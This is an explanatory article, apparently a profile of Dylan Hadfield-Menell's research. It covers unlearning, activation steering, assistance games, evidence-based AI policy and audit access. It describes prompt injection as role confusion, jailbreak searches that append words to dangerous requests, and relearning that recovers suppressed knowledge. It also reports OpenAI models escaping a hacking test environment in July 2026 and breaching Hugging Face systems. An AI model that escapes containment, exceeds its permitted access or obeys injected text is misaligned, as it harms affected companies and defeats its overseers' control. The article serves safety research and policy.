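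More recent papers apply the same practical standard to language models, where the question is whether knowledge of the insides lets someone predict or change what the model does. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for traits that spread over a whole answer, such as writing in verse instead of prose. No single word carries such a trait, so it is hard to know where to intervene. Their procedure works as follows:

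1. Collect contrasting prompts and long answers, some with the trait and some without.
2. Measure how much each component of the model contributes to the difference. A component might be an attention head, which passes information between positions in the text.
3. Choose the components with the strongest effect and adjust those to steer the model.

They applied it to refusal, to flattery of the user and to changes of style. Hadfield-Menell was again last author.

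Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, and found that models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. The degree of role confusion, measured before a model had written anything, also predicted its later behaviour, so a developer could in principle check for the confusion in advance.

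### Removing harmful knowledge

Developers don't want models to have certain dangerous knowledge. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. The sure way is to train a new model without the data that contains them, but that costs too much, so developers try to get the same effect by adjusting the finished model. A model that stops answering questions on a subject may have lost the knowledge, or may only have learned not to output it.

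Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), with Casper and Hadfield-Menell as senior authors, addressed this in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They set out a range of tests instead of relying on one. A single test would be another proxy, which a method could satisfy without removing the knowledge.

Later work has supported the suspicion. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built on Deeb and Roger's finding that a model that relearns part of the removed material tends to recover the rest. Qian and colleagues explain that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place and adds something that suppresses it. If one suppressor covers all the material, undoing it for one part also undoes it for the rest.

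Qian and colleagues therefore tried to create several suppressors. They divide the material into parts, say A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training on B and C, then unlearns A and B while training on C, and finally unlearns all three. By the end, A should have its own suppressor as well as those it shares with the other parts. If the model later relearns B, the shared suppressors disappear but A's own remains.

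They first tried this on a toy problem, using a small program that sorts points on a plane. The program's accuracy on part A fell from 100% to about 2% after unlearning.

| Accuracy after relearning | Standard unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| On A, after relearning B | 93% | 30% |
| On B, after relearning A | 93% | 96% |

The protection worked in only one direction. In a second toy problem, with short sequences of three symbols, it worked in both directions but was partial. Accuracy started at 91% and recovered to 76–78% after standard unlearning, compared with 51–53% after layered unlearning.

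Qian and colleagues then tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on sets of questions that included dangerous knowledge. They considered only versions that lost no more than 10% of their accuracy on the general questions that the model was still meant to answer. Layering helped with both unlearning methods they tried. It helped less with one, and the order of the parts again mattered with the other. A stronger kind of retraining removed much of the advantage. It raised recovery by 5% on average for the standard method, and by 6% to 10% for the layered one. Layered unlearning is an improvement, but developers can't safely assume that the knowledge it removes is gone.

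Latent adversarial training, a related defence, disturbs a model's internal activity and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses inputs designed to make the model misbehave. Somebody has to come up with those inputs, so it works poorly against failures that nobody has imagined. In March 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training as a defence against unforeseen failures. In July, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported that it made language models more robust against persistent harmful behaviours. Casper was the last author of that paper, and Hadfield-Menell was second to last.

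Later evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that the defence has not solved the problem. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Che, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and others as evidence that changes made after a model's main training are often shallow. In his University of Maryland talk, Casper described both closed systems and those with downloadable weights as persistently vulnerable. Neither source measures how much latent adversarial training helps, so it may still make misuse harder without preventing it.

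### Assistance and cooperation

The group has also continued Hadfield-Menell's doctoral work on assistance games. In CIRL, he and his colleagues gave the robot a fixed set of possible preferences, Θ. In the office-supplies example, Θ contained only the possible trade-offs between paperclips and staples.

People can bring up things in conversation that a list like that leaves out. Someone who asks a household robot to tidy the living room may add that a baby is asleep next door. If no preference in Θ involves noise, the robot can't learn that noise matters. Its updated belief in a preference is proportional to its starting belief times how well the preference explains what the person did, so a starting belief of zero stays at zero whatever the person says. This is an extreme case of the problem with the coffee robot in his dissertation, whose model left out its owner's budget.

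Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) extended the model to open conversation in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, where the designer no longer has to supply a fixed list of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell was last author and is Ma's doctoral adviser. The paper follows their 2024 work on inferring goals from dialogue, an early version of which was runner-up for best paper at a robotics workshop. Language suits this purpose because a person can mention a goal that the designer never considered. But the robot now has to come up with candidate goals itself, instead of comparing every goal on a list, and it may still miss the one that matters.

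Assistance games assume that everyone wants the same thing. Learning agents with different interests can fall into a social dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) found that formal contracts lessened such dilemmas among agents that learn by trial and error. Hadfield-Menell had earlier compared reward functions with contracts, but in this paper the agents make contracts with each other.

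In a hypothetical example, two agents fish the same lake, and each can hold back or overfish. A contract can change their behaviour by requiring whoever overfishes to give the other 2 points.

| One agent's choice | The other's choice | Its points without the contract | Its points with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Overfish | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Overfish | 0 | 2 |
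| Overfish | Overfish | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, each agent gains a point by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and get 1 point each. With it, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both get 3. Each agent therefore has a selfish reason to sign. The contract doesn't change what the agents want, which is an advantage when different people own them. But it works only if somebody can see who overfished and penalize them, and if its terms cover the harm. An agent that finds a way to damage the lake without catching fish faces no penalty.

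## What does he say about AI risk and regulation, and what roles has he taken outside the university?

Hadfield-Menell's public statements about AI risk start from the problem that a contract or a reward function covers only what somebody thought to write into it. In a Future of Life Institute profile, he explains his interest in existential safety by noting that with AI systems "you often get what you can measure". Simple measures of value are the easiest to build into a system, so more and more resources may go towards them and away from other things people care about. The profile is undated, but it calls him an assistant professor, which puts it between 2021 and mid-2025.

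Existential safety usually means preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The loss he describes is slower and can happen without a machine turning against people.

### Recommendation systems

He had already applied this worry to recommendation systems in his Imbue interview of 11 May 2021. He said that companies can make a lot of money by optimising for engagement or watch time, while the harms are hard to measure. He called this a real threat to human flourishing and thought there was good evidence that it was already happening.

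He also doubted that people would notice in time. He said that philosophers in the 1700s argued over whether temperature could be measured, because they used the word for the whole experience of damp cold, dry cold and so on. Scientists then found a useful quantity that was easy to measure, and "temperature" came to mean that quantity. Measures of humidity and wind chill have since restored some of what it left out. He feared that AI systems would redefine other things people value in the same way, but that nothing would later be added to restore what was lost.

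Hadfield-Menell attributes part of the problem to an imbalance of information. A platform has billions of observations of what people click on, but whether a click is good may depend on one decision by the designers, which can't hold much information however carefully they make it. Early systems optimised for clicks, for example, so publishers learned to write clickbait headlines. The platforms then had to notice the pattern, name it, and find a way to measure it, for instance by checking whether people came straight back after following a link. He and Zhuang had analysed this kind of regular revision of a proxy, but here the company alone decides what to revise.

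His proposed alternative in the Imbue interview was a marketplace of metrics. Outside organisations would publish measurements of content, and users would choose which ones should shape what they see. Suppose a user gives a truthfulness metric a weight of 0.6 and predicted interest a weight of 0.4:

| Video | Predicted interest | Truthfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
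| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A system that ranks by interest alone shows A first, while this user sees B first. The numbers are invented, but Hadfield-Menell proposed the division of labour. A civil rights group might maintain a hate speech metric and update it as new slurs appear. The platform, or a regulator, would decide which metrics to allow and how far users could turn them up or down. He thought this would be easier to regulate than the current arrangement, where companies define their metrics internally. He also thought it would suit a global platform better, because local groups know what counts as hate speech where they live.

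He raised several objections himself. People can be less happy with more choices, as a well-known study of jam shoppers suggested, and technology executives often point out that nobody uses the existing controls. He attributed this lack of use to missing feedback, because a user who presses "show less often" has no idea what the company is promising in return. Most people would need to delegate the choice, perhaps to a relative or to an "information doctor" who would advise them on reading as a nutritionist does on food. He also wanted platforms to pay people to help work out good default settings.

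His own theorem on incomplete objectives raises a harder objection. A published truthfulness score is also a proxy, and video makers would learn to satisfy it just as publishers learned to attract clicks. Adding metrics therefore helps only if the organisations that produce them keep revising them. The marketplace would at least spread that work among people who don't profit from clicks.

He was less hopeful about manipulation. He had been working on mathematical models of people whose preferences change, and said that he and his colleagues didn't really know how to tell an acceptable change from a manipulated one. He argued that optimising for watch time gives a system an incentive to manipulate people, but that the companies hold the data and have strong incentives to ignore the problem.

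### From feeds to AI agents

His more recent statements are mostly about AI agents, which act for people instead of only choosing what to show them. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design*, part of the funder's 2025 impact report, describes his work on assistants that track their uncertainty about a user's goals and ask before acting. When an assistant handles someone's calendar, inbox and finances, one wrong assumption can cause a series of mistakes.

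Asking the user doesn't help when the decision isn't the user's alone. By March 2026, Hadfield-Menell was working on this problem with Gillian Hadfield and Rakshit Trivedi, a postdoctoral researcher in his group. Suppose a retailer's AI agent chooses suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and a local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover this. A human buyer would have some sense of what the community would tolerate, and the researchers want agents to have the same ability. They call an agent normatively competent if, across the communities it might enter, it does nearly as well as an agent that knew each community's rules from the start.

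Such an agent might just be good at not getting caught, so they propose a second measure. It counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the community's settled pattern of behaviour would involve, including those nobody would have punished.

They propose new institutions for agents to consult, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries write down what a community expects, produce worked examples and answer agents' questions as they arise. Members would be chosen through democratic procedures rather than by developers. Some of this goes back to 2021, when Hadfield-Menell told Imbue that a system could learn to predict, as a fact about the world, what a group will punish. The marketplace of metrics also kept the company from defining good behaviour, but it left most of the choices to individual users. Under the new proposal, a community can also make rules that bind everyone's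 agents.

This is a research agenda, so there is no working institution to judge it by. One danger is that a body advising millions of agents could spread a bad ruling to all of them at once. People would also have a strong incentive to take control of it.

Hadfield-Menell asked similar questions on 30 April 2026, when he moderated a panel on AI alignment at MIT's Ethics of Computing Research Symposium. According to Diehl (2026), in *The crucial human component in computing and AI*, they included who decides which values go into an ethical framework and how to allow for distortion as values pass from user to machine. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, compared a good AI system to a judge, who needs decent character but still has to interpret the rules.

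Hadfield-Menell has also argued for safeguards and public education. In a CNN interview that MIT News summarises without giving a date, he explained that developers train language models "to give responses that people judge to be good". Such responses aren't always true or good for the reader.

### How much evidence regulation needs

In the February 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that if the harms that matter most are hard to measure, a government that waits for measurements will act late or not at all. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable in making policy, but they object to setting the bar so high that governments systematically neglect some kinds of risk. Even a serious harm will have little evidence behind it if it is new or falls on people whom researchers seldom study. Companies also hold much of the relevant information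 and can choose what to release.

They also argue from history that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 called for more evidence in order to play down the urgency of acting and delay regulation. The comparison is a fair reason to question the motives behind such calls, but it proves less about AI. The evidence against cigarettes was already strong by 1965, while some of the risks people attribute to AI remain uncertain even to researchers with no commercial interest in it.

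Their main proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They argue that a government that wants evidence-based policy should first make rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 such goals, which include:

- registering models with the government;
- risk assessments, both by the developer and by independent outsiders;
- monitoring after release;
- incident reports;
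- protection for whistleblowers.

Most of these measures govern what a company must find out and disclose without restricting what it may build, so they are easier to justify before anyone knows how large a risk is. They still cost money, and a report is useful only if a regulator has the staff to read it. Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US, and found that all seven had substantial room to adopt more of these measures.

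Five months later, Bommasani, Ho and colleagues (2025) published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in the journal *Science*. They observed that the EU had made substantial progress on regulation while the Trump administration prioritized American dominance in AI, and argued that both approaches need careful, evidence-based policy to succeed. Regulation based on guesswork may burden useful products and miss the real danger.

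The two groups disagree less than the titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to generate evidence, by encouraging tests before release, requiring more openness about safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Much of this overlaps with the 15 goals. The groups differ mainly in emphasis, with Bommasani and colleagues more worried about policy that ignores the science and Casper and colleagues about appeals to science being used as a reason to wait.

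LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, and breached some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office. LawAI contrasts this with recent assessments suggesting that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Reporting rules matter because without them, regulators depend on what a company decides to tell them.

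### What auditors need to see

Independent risk assessments also depend on what the company lets the assessor see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that auditors of the leading models had mostly been given black-box access, which let them send the model questions and read its answers. The researchers argued for giving auditors two further kinds of access.

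White-box access gives an auditor the model's internals, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose an auditor adds 20 words to a dangerous request, looking for a combination that makes the model comply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are a million ways to change one of the 20. A black-box auditor has to try them one by one, while an auditor with the weights can estimate the effect of every change in a single calculation and test only the most promising. That auditor can also retrain the model slightly, as the group's unlearning research did to expose knowledge that a model had only seemed to lose.

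Outside-the-box access lets an auditor see the model's training data, code and documentation, how the company deploys it, and the results of the company's own tests, so the auditor knows where to look for problems.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to share model weights with auditors. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a leak could give anyone both trade secrets and a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors could run white-box tests through an interface to the company's computers without holding the weights, or they could work in a secure room on the company's premises. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements, which auditors in other industries already sign. None of these removes the risk entirely, and an interface that the company controls can also limit what the auditor finds. Casper and colleagues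 therefore ask auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a shallow one.

### Open weights and deepfakes

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. That solves the auditor's problem, but it also lets users strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out 16 unsolved problems in managing this risk, from choosing training data to tracking what happens to a model after release. They ask developers to be equally open about their methods and safety tests, since weights alone don't show others how to make the next model safer. They don't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

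*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), by Kamachee, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, concludes that developers who release capable video models without filtering the data or adding safeguards are contributing to harm that they could foresee and reduce, and that the websites that distribute such models are partly responsible too. After 2022, a few image generators accounted for most of the sexual images that people made of others without consent. Their developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, released the weights and added too few safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern emerging with video in 2025.

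A determined user can retrain a filtered model on the missing material, so careful developers wouldn't end the abuse. But much of the abuse depends on being easy, and developers' choices directly affect how easy it is.

### Outside roles

Hadfield-Menell has held roles at two companies with a stake in these questions. He was CRO (most likely chief research officer, given his background) at the safety company Preamble AI, which he left in 2024. In 2022 Preamble's researchers warned OpenAI that text placed in a prompt could override a model's instructions, an attack now known as prompt injection. Hadfield-Menell's MIT group was still studying prompt injection in 2026.

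His profile also lists him as an adviser on safety and alignment to Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment*, the company calls its product interactive entertainment and says it has over 20 million visitors a month. Such a business has to decide how much weight to give the time people spend on its product, a question he raised about recommendation systems in 2021.

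Rules that require outside risk assessments would probably bring work to firms like Preamble and raise costs for firms like Character.AI. Hadfield-Menell was still at Preamble when the audit paper appeared in 2024, but had left by 2025, when he and Casper published their papers on evidence, open weights and deepfakes.

In *Smokescreen*, an April 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Casper argued that nobody can assume academic research is free of industry influence. He cited a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their funding. Hadfield-Menell, who interned at Facebook and Microsoft as a student, would fall within that 88%.
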